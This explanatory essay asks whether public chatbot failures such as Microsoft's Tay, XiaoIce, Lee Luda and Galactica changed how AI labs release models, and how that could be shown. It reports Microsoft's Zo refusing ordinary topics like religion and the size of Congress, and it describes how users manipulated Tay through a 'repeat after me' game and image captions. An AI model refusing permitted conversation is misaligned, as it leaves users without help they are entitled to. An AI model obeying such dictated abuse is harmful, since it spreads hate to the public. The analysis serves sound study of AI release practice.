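# Did public chatbot failures change how AI labs release models, and how would we know?

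## Which chatbots failed in public from 2016 to 2022, and how were models released?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The earliest date from the 1960s, and for decades their replies followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. In the 2010s developers turned to machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from large collections of text. The new systems could reply on almost any subject but were much harder to predict. Between 2016 and 2022 several companies released such systems to the public and soon had to withdraw, restrict or apologise for them. Some had produced racist abuse, some had made up scientific findings, and one was built using people's private messages.

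By 2022, the companies and institutes that build AI models (labs) had changed how they released them. Some gave access in steps, some had people attack a model before launch, and many published documents on a model's tests and limits. Most of these practices spread among makers of language models only after the best-known failure, that of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in March 2016. That timing is consistent with labs having learned from public failures, but it doesn't prove that they did.

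Other things also changed after March 2016, and any of them might have produced the same release practices even if Tay had never gone online. Language models became far more capable, which gave labs new misuse to worry about, such as mass-produced propaganda. The models also became valuable, so labs had a commercial reason to keep them on their own computers and charge for access. Academic critics and governments started asking for documentation. The fact that the failures came first therefore doesn't show that they caused the later practices.

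Here, a public failure is a case in which a released system's output or use of data draws wide criticism and leads the company to withdraw the system, restrict it or apologise. A lab's release practice is what it does before and during a release: who gets access, in what order, after which tests, and with what documentation.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. An experimental group under Lili Cheng developed the bot. Microsoft later recounted that Tay failed only days before the company's chief executive was due to announce a strategy built around conversation with machines. Tay had the persona of a 19-year-old American girl and the slogan "AI with zero chill". It replied to Twitter users' messages and captioned photographs they sent. Microsoft had built it from public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*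 (2019), and meant it to keep learning from the people who talked to it.

MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported that Microsoft's chatbot Tay had over 50,000 followers and posted more than 96,000 tweets. Tay was active for about 16 hours, so it posted about 100 tweets a minute, far more than any staff could have read first.

The simplest way to misuse Tay was a game called "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay and got a polite refusal to comment. The user then dictated the remark through the game, and Tay posted it under its own name. The captioning feature had the same weakness, since Tay would circle a face in a picture and attach a message, and users sent in pictures of Hitler. These exchanges were on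 a public timeline, so others could see what worked and try it themselves. Word spread on 4chan and 8chan, two message boards known for organised pranks and abuse. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement carried by Spokane Public Radio (2016).

A reporter for The Verge, whose article Zeus News (2016) reproduced, searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words, but others were not. During an unremarkable conversation, someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Within 15 hours Tay posted both that feminism was a "cancer" and "i love feminism now", so its output reflected associations between words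 rather than a consistent ideology.

It is still unclear where those associations came from. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, say that Tay absorbed whatever users told it to repeat, so one person's abuse could resurface in a reply to another. That is plausible, but the associations might also have been in the public data from the start, and Microsoft described that data only in general terms. The lesson of the episode depends on the source, because developers would fix the first problem by switching off live learning and the second by cleaning the data before launch. Rivas and colleagues also write that Tay went from friendly to hateful "in minutes", but the timestamps on the two tweets they have in mind are more than twelve hours apart, which would have given a person watching the account time to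 step in.

Early reports also got Tay's safeguards partly wrong. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, wrote that the company had apparently put no automatic filters on specific terms. Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, and New America describes prepared replies on a few sensitive subjects, such as the 2014 death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. In a post that Rivas and colleagues quote, Peter Lee, then Microsoft's head of research, wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot, and had turned to Twitter for a larger audience only once it was comfortable with the results.

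According to Lee, Microsoft had tested Tay and had even widened its audience in steps. The company gave this account during the scandal, and nobody outside could check it, but it counts against the simplest story, that labs released chatbots without testing them until Tay failed. Microsoft's tests had missed hostile users acting together. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Lee conceded "a critical oversight for this specific attack", presumably referring to this gap.

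Just past midnight, Tay's account signed off with a message about needing sleep, and on the Thursday morning Microsoft was deleting tweets. The company first told reporters that it was "making some adjustments", then that it had taken the bot offline, and on 25 March Lee apologised. Five days later, staff who were testing Tay accidentally put it back on Twitter. It got stuck repeating a message that users were too fast and should take a rest, which reached more than 200,000 feeds, according to Rivas and colleagues. Microsoft took Tay down again, made the account private, and never brought it back.

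### The contrast with XiaoIce

Microsoft had some reason for confidence before it launched Tay. It had run a chatbot called XiaoIce (also spelled Xiaobing) in China since 2014, and Lee presented Tay as a test of whether the idea would be as captivating in a very different culture. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues at Microsoft, 2018) reports that XiaoIce had 20 million active users in August 2015 and 660 million in July 2018, by which time it was running in five countries.

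After Tay's collapse, comparing it with XiaoIce became a standard part of the story. Some coverage called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" bot, according to an essay from Santa Clara University. Rivas and colleagues credit XiaoIce with 40 million conversations without any major issue. They seem to have meant 40 million users, since Zhou and colleagues count more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015. They are also wrong that it had no major issues.

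Microsoft launched XiaoIce on 29 May 2014 on WeChat, a messaging app owned by the Chinese company Tencent. Users added it to 1.5 million chat groups within 72 hours, according to Zhou and colleagues, but Tencent removed it three days after the launch. China Daily (2014) reported that Tencent accused the bot of prompting users to add it to group chats and creating large numbers of spam accounts. Microsoft denied this, insisted that the customer information on its servers was safe, and called the removal a "brutal murder". Tencent also said that the bot could leak people's chat history, and it published screenshots of "lewd language", according to the South China Morning Post. Microsoft had relaunched XiaoIce by September, according to China Daily's *Microsoft tries again with chat robot Xiaobing* (2014).

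Almost two years before Tay, a Chinese platform had removed another Microsoft chatbot within days, over privacy and foul language. If public failures reliably made companies more cautious, Microsoft should have been more careful with Tay, but launching it to all of Twitter does not seem careful. One could reply that a dispute with a Chinese platform over spam is a much weaker shock than worldwide ridicule. That may be right, but it supports only the narrower claim that companies become more cautious when the embarrassment is large enough.

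Vanian argues that censorship protected XiaoIce from a failure like Tay's, because the bot drew its language from a heavily policed web where the authorities would probably shut down anyone trying to corrupt it. This is plausible, but BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had also released a similar bot in Japan without a disaster like Tay's, and Japan has no such system of censorship. Design probably mattered too. Until 2017, XiaoIce's main conversation engine worked by retrieval, picking replies from a store of existing ones, which made it harder to corrupt quickly than a bot that posts whatever a stranger dictates. For the Chinese persona, Zhou and colleagues had also sorted millions of users by whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying and the like, and modelled the character on the well-behaved ones. Microsoft confirmed to Fortune (2016) that it filtered XiaoIce on a range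 of topics, but it did not name them, and the confirmation came in November, eight months after Tay.

Censorship also creates failures out of answers that an American company would hardly notice. In August 2017 Tencent pulled XiaoIce from another of its apps, QQ, together with a Chinese bot called BabyQ. The Register's *Off-messenger* (2017), relying on the Financial Times, reported that both had given answers likely to displease the Chinese government. BabyQ had told users that it did not love the Communist Party.

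### The other cases and their faults

The faults in these cases are of four kinds, and several systems had more than one.

Tay made the public aware of manipulation by users, who look for inputs that make a system misbehave and share the ones that work. A chatbot can also produce offensive text it learned from its training data, even when nobody means harm. Nearly two years after Tay, Metz and Collins reported in *To give AI the gift of gab* an estimate by Alex Lebrun of Facebook's AI laboratory in Paris that about one in a thousand responses from the newer chatbots would be racist, aggressive or otherwise unwanted. At Tay's volume, that rate would produce nearly a hundred such tweets in a day, even if no users tried to provoke them.

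Invented facts are false statements that a model produces in the same fluent style as true ones. Misuse of private data differs from the other three because all the harm can happen before the system produces any text.

The table gives the main cases after Tay, up to the eve of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

| Date | System | What happened | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | BabyQ and XiaoIce, on Tencent's QQ (China) | Gave politically unwelcome answers; Tencent removed both | Offensive text (to the authorities), from training data or from users |
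| December 2020 to January 2021 | Lee Luda, Scatter Lab (South Korea) | Made hateful remarks about minorities and drew on private messages; Scatter Lab suspended it | Misuse of private data; offensive text learned from data |
| April 2021 | AI Dungeon, Latitude (US) | Wrote sexual scenes involving children in a text game; Latitude added a filter | Manipulation by users; offensive text learned from data |
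| October 2021 | Delphi, Allen Institute for AI (US) | Gave racist and sexist moral verdicts; the institute added warnings and revised it | Offensive text learned from data |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3, Meta (US) | Repeated antisemitic stereotypes and false election claims; Meta kept it online | Offensive text learned from data; invented facts |
| November 2022 | Galactica, Meta (US) | Wrote false but scholarly-looking science; Meta took the demo down within three days | Invented facts |

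Some of these cases fit the definition of a public failure only loosely. In the QQ case, the platform withdrew the chatbots, and Microsoft was only one of the two developers. BlenderBot 3 stayed online, so whether it belongs depends on how much weight one gives Meta's expressions of regret. Delphi answered moral questions and did not really chat, and AI Dungeon was a game. They are worth including because the public used all of them in the same way, by typing something and getting text back.

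Which release practice could have helped depends on the kind of fault. Hostile testers might well have found Tay's "repeat after me" problem in an hour. Admitting Lee Luda's users a few thousand at a time would not have helped the people whose messages Scatter Lab had already used. The useful testers for Galactica would have been scientists who could tell that a plausible reference did not exist. The claim that labs became more careful after the failures is therefore too vague to test. If a failure did change a lab's conduct, we should find a change that addresses that particular fault.

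### Ways of releasing a model

A lab can put a model before other people in several ways, and they differ mainly in how much control the lab keeps.

An open-weight release gives a lab the least control. The lab publishes the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set by training. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the lab cannot recall it later. With gated access, the lab approves each person or organisation through an application, a waiting list or a contract. Approved users may receive the weights themselves or only the use of the model.

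When a lab offers only an interface, the model stays on the lab's computers. Users send text and get text back, often from inside their own software. The lab can filter and log this traffic and cut off abusive users. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 this way in 2020 and also gated access with a waiting list. AI Dungeon ran on that interface, so its trouble in 2021 was as much OpenAI's problem as Latitude's.

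A public demo is a web page where anyone can try the model for free, usually under the label of research. Delphi, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica were all public demos. A product is a finished service that a company offers under its own brand for regular use, like XiaoIce or Lee Luda. Tay falls between the two. Microsoft called it a machine learning project but gave it a name, a personality and a Twitter account, and most people who talked to it probably had little sense that they were taking part in an experiment.

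Labs often combine these forms of release, so a withdrawal may be less complete than it looks. Meta published Galactica's weights alongside the demo, and the weights remained available after Meta closed the demo.

Staged release means giving access in steps, by size of model or by group of users, with time to study the effects between steps. A gradual rollout alone is little evidence of caution, because businesses have long entered markets one at a time. XiaoIce, for example, spread from one app to many and from China to Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia over about three years. To count that as staged release, we would need evidence that the company paused to look for harm and was prepared to stop if it found any.

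Red-teaming is having people or programs try to make a system misbehave, before or after release, so that the lab can find its faults. A model card is a short document published with a model that describes the model's intended use, tests and limits. A system card is a longer document that describes the tests and safeguards of a whole deployed system, including the filters and rules around the model.

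### What a list of famous failures leaves out

The table includes only failures that made the news, which are not a representative sample. NDTV reports that in 2014 Anthony Garvan made a game called Bot or Not? in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a program. The program learned from its earlier conversations, as Tay did, and it went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. Garvan described this in a post in the week of Tay's collapse, when such stories suddenly had an audience. Ingram mentions that in 2015 the website Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot to retweet passages of *Mein Kampf*. That failure was at least reported when it happened, but few people remember it.

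The number of articles about a failure measures how widely the story spread, not how serious the fault was or how much it worried anyone inside the company. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms drawn mostly from the press, lists 28 reports for Tay and 16 for the two bots on QQ. Several of those 16 retell a single Financial Times story.

The table also omits releases where nothing went wrong. Accounts of Tay mention Microsoft's Japanese bot, Rinna, only as a contrast, and there must be many chatbots from these years that nobody wrote about because they caused no trouble. Every company in the table had a failure to react to, so we cannot tell from the table whether companies without one adopted the same practices anyway. That makes it harder to determine whether the failures led to those practices.

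Systems that a lab built, tested and decided not to release are the hardest to find, because a chatbot that never launched produces no incident and usually no article. If Tay's failure frightened other companies, the effect would be largest among these systems.

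## What would show that a failure changed a lab's releases?

A public failure changed a lab's releases only if the failure happened, people at the lab noticed it and drew a lesson from it, they then altered a rule or routine, and later releases differed as a result. It must also be true that those releases would not have differed without the failure. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence that would support it |
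|---|---|
| The failure happened | Press reports, screenshots, the withdrawal itself |
| The lab noticed | A public statement, an internal review |
| It drew a lesson | An account of the cause that is specific enough to act on |
| It altered a rule or routine | A dated policy, a required test, a person with the power to stop a launch |
| Later releases differed | Records of who got access, when, and after which tests, for launches before and after the failure |
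| They would not have differed otherwise | Plans from before the failure that lack the change; similar labs that had no failure and did not change |

The first two steps are easy to establish for the cases here, because a company will almost certainly notice a failure that makes the news. It can easily overlook a near miss, though. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) describes an example from NASA. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA barely investigated. The following year the same kind of accident destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven, and the investigation led to 29 recommended changes. A chatbot's near miss would be a vile reply that one user sees and nobody posts.

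Drawing a lesson is harder, partly because people look for someone to blame. The management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives how many of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy. They usually said 2% to 5%, but they also said that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy, so many people kept quiet about failures and the lessons were lost (quoted in Bennett and Snyder, 2017, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*). A chatbot company can also blame its users, and may then see no reason to change its own launches.

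Organisations probably fail most often at turning a lesson into routine practice. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on their machine-learning systems. Ten said they feared poisoning most, an attack in which someone corrupts the data a system learns from. The interviewers thought Tay's fame might be the reason, and one financial technology firm named the attack on Tay as an example of what worried it. Yet 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer did not secure their machine-learning systems. Most of these organisations were not AI labs but businesses and institutions such as banks, hospitals and security firms, and only two built such systems from scratch, so the findings can't be assumed to hold for AI labs. But they show that people can know about a failure, worry about it and still do nothing.

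Learning depends on opportunity, motivation and ability, according to a review by Kristina Dahlin and colleagues that the Stockholm School of Economics summarised in *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020). They also warn of spurious successes, in which a faulty process happens to end well. A lab that launches a poorly tested chatbot without incident may conclude that its tests were good enough.

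### Comparing before with after, and firm with firm

The simplest test is to compare a lab's releases before and after a failure. This test is weak when the technology changes quickly. A lab that opened a chatbot to everyone in 2016 and offered a far more capable model by waiting list in 2020 may have become more cautious, or it may just have had a different kind of product to release. There are also very few releases to compare, often one or two on each side. And after a company's worst launch, its next one will probably go better whatever the company does, an effect called regression to the mean.

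The timing of a new rule is weak evidence that a failure led to a change. A rule announced within weeks of the failure is better evidence than one announced four years later. But a company criticized in the press has a reason to announce a rule quickly, whether or not it means to follow it.

A second test compares companies that had a public chatbot failure with companies that did not. If both groups became more cautious by the same amount, a shared cause is more likely. This addresses one weakness of the before-and-after test, since better models and new regulations affect every company. However, failures do not happen to companies at random. Only companies that release chatbots to the public can have these failures, and they may be bolder, larger or more interested in consumers than the rest.

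The groups are also tiny, so chance alone could produce an apparent pattern. Suppose four labs had a public failure and four did not, and four of the eight later took up red-teaming. Even if failures had no effect, there would be about a 24% chance that at least three of the four adopters were labs that had a public failure.

A more awkward problem is that every lab saw the same news. If Tay's failure frightened them all equally, comparing Microsoft with its competitors would show no difference, even if the effect was large. The comparison can detect only any extra effect on the lab whose own chatbot failed.

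### Tracing the process

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about a single case by looking for the traces each possible cause would leave. If a failure led a lab to introduce a launch review, we might find a meeting soon after the failure, a memo about it, and tests for the fault that caused it. If the lab introduced the review to satisfy business customers, we would expect to find contracts and sales documents in which customers ask for one.

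The more likely a trace is under one explanation than under the other, the more useful it is. The percentages in the following example are guesses. Suppose that before looking at any evidence, we think a failure is as likely to have changed a firm's releases as not, so the odds are 1 to 1.

The firm has apologised and promised to learn lessons. Say that such an apology is 95% likely if the failure changed the firm and 85% likely if it did not, because nearly every company apologises. We multiply the odds by the ratio of the two percentages:

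1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 1.12

Odds of 1.12 to 1 are a probability of 1.12 ÷ 2.12, or about 53%, so the apology has raised our estimate only about three percentage points from 50%. Microsoft's apology for Tay is weak evidence of this kind.

Now suppose we find an internal rule that names the failure as its reason. Even firms that changed may not write such a thing down, so say it is 30% likely if the failure changed the firm. It is only 2% likely if it did not, since the firm would have little reason to write it. The ratio is 15, and the odds become:

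1.12 × (0.30 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 16.8

That is a probability of about 94%, and the rule accounts for nearly all of the increase. If we had searched the firm's files and found no such rule, the probability would have fallen only from 53% to about 44%, because most firms that changed would not have written one either. An outsider who can't search the files learns even less from not finding one.

The result depends heavily on the 2%. If firms that had not changed wrote such rules for show 10% of the time, the final figure would be 77%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, so the method can't give a precise answer. But it makes people state how surprising the evidence would be if they were wrong, a step that is easy to skip when arguing in words.

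Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the firm changed. Among firms that changed, those that apologised must be as likely as the others to have written the rule, and the same must hold among firms that did not change. That is doubtful, since the same managers may be responsible for both the apology and the rule. But it hardly matters in this example, because almost every firm apologises anyway, so no overlap consistent with the percentages above could bring the answer below about 93%.

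Overlap matters much more between two strong pieces of evidence. Suppose a company blog post quotes the internal rule. Counting the post as separate evidence with a ratio of 15 would raise the probability to 99.6%, although the post adds almost nothing. This is a danger with chatbot failures because many articles often repeat a single company statement.

Process tracing works better than the other two tests when there are only a handful of firms to study, but it relies on documents, and companies choose which ones outsiders see. It also can't easily show that a change depended on the failure. A rule that names a failure is good evidence that the failure played a part, but the firm might have adopted much the same rule a year later without it.

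### Microsoft after Code Red

More than a decade before Tay, Microsoft changed its practices after a public embarrassment. In July 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers), attacked IIS, Microsoft's software for running websites. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, the worm got in through an error in a single line of code that ran by default. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and had its developers work with security experts to fix all known security bugs.

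This led to a process called the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner and Howard (2005), who worked at Microsoft, describe it in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. Product teams had to work out during design how someone might attack their software. They then had to scan the code with automated tools, review it by hand, and feed it malformed input to see what broke. Before release, a security team from outside the product group did a final review. Engineers took security training every year. By 2005 Microsoft was making the process mandatory for any software that handled personal data, connected to the internet or was meant for use in organisations.

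Microsoft also measured results. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to its successor, Windows Vista, and by 91% from the database program SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. They add that 122 organisations, including Google, IBM and Facebook, had adopted the process in some form.

Microsoft's case is a useful yardstick for AI labs because there is evidence for nearly every step from the failure to the changed release. Microsoft halted development on a known date and at a known cost, named its new process, and had people outside the product team review the software before launch. The remedy also addressed the fault. Code Red exploited code that ran by default, and one principle of the new process was to switch off features that most users did not need. Lipner and Howard report that in the two years after the next version of IIS came out,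 Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for it, about a component that was not installed by default.

Even so, the link to Code Red is uncertain. Lipner and Howard never mention the worm, and they attribute the process to market forces, the protection of critical infrastructure and the need for public trust. They also say that Microsoft had set up a team to improve the security of Windows "well before" 2002. The evidence that Code Red was the cause is therefore limited to the timing, the fit between the fault and the remedy, and an account that Microsoft employees wrote nearly two decades later. That is probably enough to believe that the worm mattered, but not to show that Microsoft would have carried on as before without it.

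It is also hard to say how much of the fall in vulnerabilities the process caused. *Stakes Are High for Vista Security*, an article in the trade publication Datamation, described Vista as largely a thorough rewrite of older code. A rewrite removes old mistakes whatever process the developers follow, though it can also introduce new ones. In response to a related doubt, Microsoft pointed out that Vista contained more code than the updated version of XP and was still on course for about half as many vulnerabilities. More code usually means more bugs, so this counts in favour of the process.

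The number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on how many people are looking for them, not only on how many exist, and a product with fewer users attracts fewer of those people. Lipner and Howard made one comparison that avoids the problem of a new product, by counting bulletins for SQL Server 2000 in the 24 months before and the 24 months after an update that came out of the security work. The number fell, but it probably would have fallen somewhat anyway, since researchers had already found the easier bugs in the first period. Lipner and Howard wrote that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims because the samples were small.

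Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Microsoft counted 84 vulnerabilities in the first two and a half years of one version of its server software and 49 in the next, Windows Server 2003, a fall of 42%. An InfoWorld article that Microsoft quoted on a company blog said the company's security had improved "especially compared to its main competitors", which makes an industry-wide trend a less likely explanation. Most of these figures come from Microsoft and make its own process look good. The process probably caused much of the fall, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of the rewriting and of changes in who was looking for bugs.

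### What firms in other industries learned

People remember Code Red partly because Microsoft responded to it. Studies that follow every firm in an industry are less prone to this selection bias because they also include firms that didn't respond to failures.

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents between 1983 and 1997. They treated a fall in an airline's rate of these events as learning, after adjusting for its size, age, profits and other factors. Airlines seemed to learn a little from their own errors. Each additional recent event was associated with about 0.04 fewer later events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.

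The causes of the errors mattered more. Two coders sorted the causes in the official accident reports into 23 categories. Airlines whose past errors had varied causes improved more than airlines whose errors were all alike, perhaps because varied causes make it harder to simply blame the pilot. This held mainly for airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Large carriers with mixed fleets showed no such benefit and seemed to learn from the whole industry's experience. Airlines did not reliably learn more from severe accidents, either. Across all airlines, those with worse past accidents tended to have higher rates later. Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that some apparent changes might reflect how investigators wrote their reports. For instance, a decline in recorded pilot error could mean that pilots made fewer mistakes or that investigators had become less ready to blame them.

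In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. A railroad benefited more from its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it aspired to, and more from other railroads' experience when the rate was far from that level. In *My Accident or Yours?*, which covers the same industry and years, Dahlin and Baum (2025) found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own. They did so mostly through outside bodies that investigated accidents and then issued recommendations or rules.

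The railroads' overall safety record is a poor measure of how much they learned from crashes. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours deregulation, attributes about 89% of the fall in their accident rate between 1978 and 2013 to the Staggers Act, which freed railroads from many economic controls in 1980. If that estimate is even roughly right, most of the fall didn't come from lessons from crashes. The law can't easily explain why some railroads learned more than others, though, because it applied to the whole industry.

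The strongest claim that organisations learn from their own failures comes from *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), which examined orbital launches by companies and governments. According to a summary in strategy+business, *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed were less likely to fail later than those with no failures on record. After a year, they also retained 89% of what they had learned from failures, compared with 34% of what they had learned from successes.

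Bennett and Snyder identified a statistical problem that calls for caution about all of these results. The usual method predicts each outcome from the numbers of past successes and failures. They ran it on random data in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failing and no learning was possible. The method still produced strong evidence of learning from failure.

This happens because the method in effect divides the record into stretches in which the number of past failures stays the same. Each stretch, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes that ends in one failure. Failure therefore always comes when the stretch's count of successes is at its highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. Past failures then seem to make it less likely, because the method has to offset the false increase in risk from past successes. A second flaw makes these false effects look statistically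 significant far too often.

Bennett and Snyder then studied US liver transplants between 1989 and 2011. The usual method again showed learning, but the effect was only half as large as in random data. When they switched to a method based only on the most recent operations, the apparent learning disappeared. After a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, slightly more likely to die.

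They list the 2007 railroad study, the launch study and the airline study as using similar methods. They do not claim to have refuted these studies, since each differs from the standard model in ways that might reduce the problem. The committee that gave their paper an award went further, saying in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* that without the corrections, qualitative studies are more informative than the statistical ones. The qualitative studies mostly find that learning from failure is the exception.

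How organisations learn from failure differs by industry. Launch organisations and the simpler airlines seem to have learned from their own failures. The large airlines and the railroads seem to have learned mainly from the failures of others. The transplant centres showed little sign of learning from their own failures, and Bennett and Snyder did not test whether they learned from one another's. A failure alone is therefore weak grounds for expecting a company to change.

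AI companies may well learn less from failures than airlines do. Schulze, Barlow and Angus note in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that most of the evidence for learning comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. Much less is known about innovative work, where failures are common and their causes less clear. Chatbots are closer to innovative work. The source of Tay's worst associations is still uncertain, and labs often replace a model before anyone fully understands it. Airlines and railroads also had outside investigators who published causes and recommendations. No such body examined chatbot failures between 2016 and 2022, so AI labs largely lacked the means by which railroads learned most.

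In other respects, AI companies can respond to failures more easily than airlines can. A lab that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every user at once, while an airline has to retrain crews and refit aircraft. Competitors can also read a chatbot's worst replies the day they appear and try the same prompts on their own systems. That would make it easy to learn from another company's failure, but the learning would be hard to document because a company has little reason to announce that a competitor's mistake changed its plans.

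## Did Microsoft release chatbots differently after Tay?

Microsoft did release its later chatbots differently. It says it had already tested Tay before launch, contrary to the usual story that Tay taught the company to do such testing. Microsoft built its next bot, Zo, to refuse a long list of subjects, which is a smaller change but the easiest to trace to Tay. The company prepared its Bing chatbot of February 2023 far more thoroughly than Tay, but that was seven years later, and Tay was only one of several possible reasons.

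### What Microsoft said it had learned

If Microsoft learned anything about testing from Tay, it was probably what to test for. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction*, Microsoft's apology of 25 March 2016, Peter Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". That aim differs from finding out how badly a hostile crowd could make the bot behave, and a tester checking that conversations are pleasant has no reason to dictate slurs. But Lee also wrote that the team had prepared for many types of abuse, so it had not overlooked hostile users completely.

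Lee promised to fix the weakness that users had exploited, and to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. He argued that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that doing AI well means working with many people, "often in public forums". He did not promise a smaller audience for the next chatbot, and his advice to enter each forum with "great caution" did not rule out launching it to millions of people.

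Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was more specific six months later, in a September 2016 interview with Quartz. He said one of his biggest lessons from Tay was that AI has to withstand attacks. He compared the episode to a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops working. He called the AI equivalent a "corpus attack", meaning that attackers poison the corpus, or body of text, that a system learns from.

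Nadella also asked whether a company should launch on a public corpus or "in a different corpus first and watch". That is close to staged release, and it suggests that Tay had made him think about who should get a chatbot first. But he put it as a question, and he described such techniques as things the company was still learning. He also complained that the media no longer distinguished between a prototype and a finished product. One could conclude that prototypes therefore need more care, or only that reporters had been unfair to Tay.

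At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* in 2017, Nadella said Tay had "really influenced our design principles", according to Shepherd in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. He said the first requirement was to foresee such attacks. This is better evidence of a change than the apology, because by then Microsoft had less need to sound sorry. But Nadella was promoting a book about how Microsoft had renewed itself, and a story about learning from failure suits such a book. He also did not name any rule that a future launch would have to satisfy.

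### Zo, the chatbot that would not talk politics

In October 2016, David Forstrom, Microsoft's director of conversational computing, called Tay "a learning experience" and told VentureBeat, "We won't back down." In December, less than nine months after Tay's failure, Microsoft (2016) introduced Zo, a chatbot built on the technology behind XiaoIce and its Japanese counterpart, Rinna.

Zo launched only on Kik, a messaging app. A vile reply there would reach only the people in one conversation, whereas Tay had posted replies publicly on Twitter. Starting on Kik also fits Nadella's remark about launching somewhere else first and watching. However, Tay had also been on Kik, and by mid-2018 Zo had spread to Facebook Messenger, Skype, GroupMe and Twitter. XiaoIce had also moved from app to app, so starting on one app and moving to others may just have been how Microsoft's chatbot teams worked.

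Zo's refusals were a clearer change. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that Zo turned down questions about Hillary Clinton, Brexit and Black Lives Matter. After refusing to discuss politics four times, it suggested talking about who invented the first pickle. VentureBeat found that Zo wouldn't give the number of elected representatives in Congress. After three questions about the alt-right and the Nazis, it said "Bye!" Zo also couldn't interpret pictures, so users couldn't repeat the captioning trick they had used on Tay, but Microsoft may not have built that feature yet.

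Tay is the obvious explanation for Zo's refusals, but Zo might have inherited them along with XiaoIce's technology. Two weeks before Zo appeared, CNN had observed XiaoIce avoiding questions about Tiananmen Square. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (2018) reports details that favour the Tay explanation. The writer, who had tried Zo periodically for more than a year, got a condescending brush-off after telling it that a song had been playing at a bar mitzvah, but a friendly answer after mentioning church on Sunday. If Microsoft had told Zo to avoid religion in general, it should have brushed off both. If the company was mainly afraid of another antisemitic outburst, it would have blocked Jewish subjects first, which is closer to what the writer found.

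The Quartz writer thought Zo's restrictions were worse than the problem they were meant to fix, and called them "censorship without context". Zo responded sympathetically when the writer mentioned being bullied, but said it had no interest in chatting about religion when the writer mentioned being bullied for being Muslim. Microsoft answered that it was using "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation", and the restrictions on a few terms loosened soon after Quartz asked about them. Microsoft had built Zo for teenagers, who are more likely to want to talk about a bar mitzvah or a hijab than to organise a raid from a message board. Its protections against people like Tay's attackers also stopped Zo from discussing some of the things its intended users might want to talk about.

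Zo's filters didn't always work. In July 2017, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent". This was its fourth message and followed a question about healthcare. Filters that check users' messages for forbidden subjects would miss this kind of remark, because Zo apparently raised the subject itself. Microsoft called such behaviour rare, said it had acted to eliminate it, and kept Zo running.

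It is less clear whether Microsoft fixed the weakness Nadella had singled out, which was that strangers could corrupt what a chatbot learns. A spokesperson told Quartz in 2018 that Zo still learned from its conversations, and mentioned "real-time human injection" without explaining it. Pandorabots, another chatbot company, had a simple safeguard. A human supervisor had to approve anything a bot learned from one user before the bot could use it with others. The company's chief executive said 4chan users had tried several times to corrupt one of its bots and failed. Microsoft may have had a similar rule for Zo. Microsoft reported no coordinated attempts to corrupt Zo, so outsiders could not tell how well its defences would have worked.

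### The 2018 guidelines

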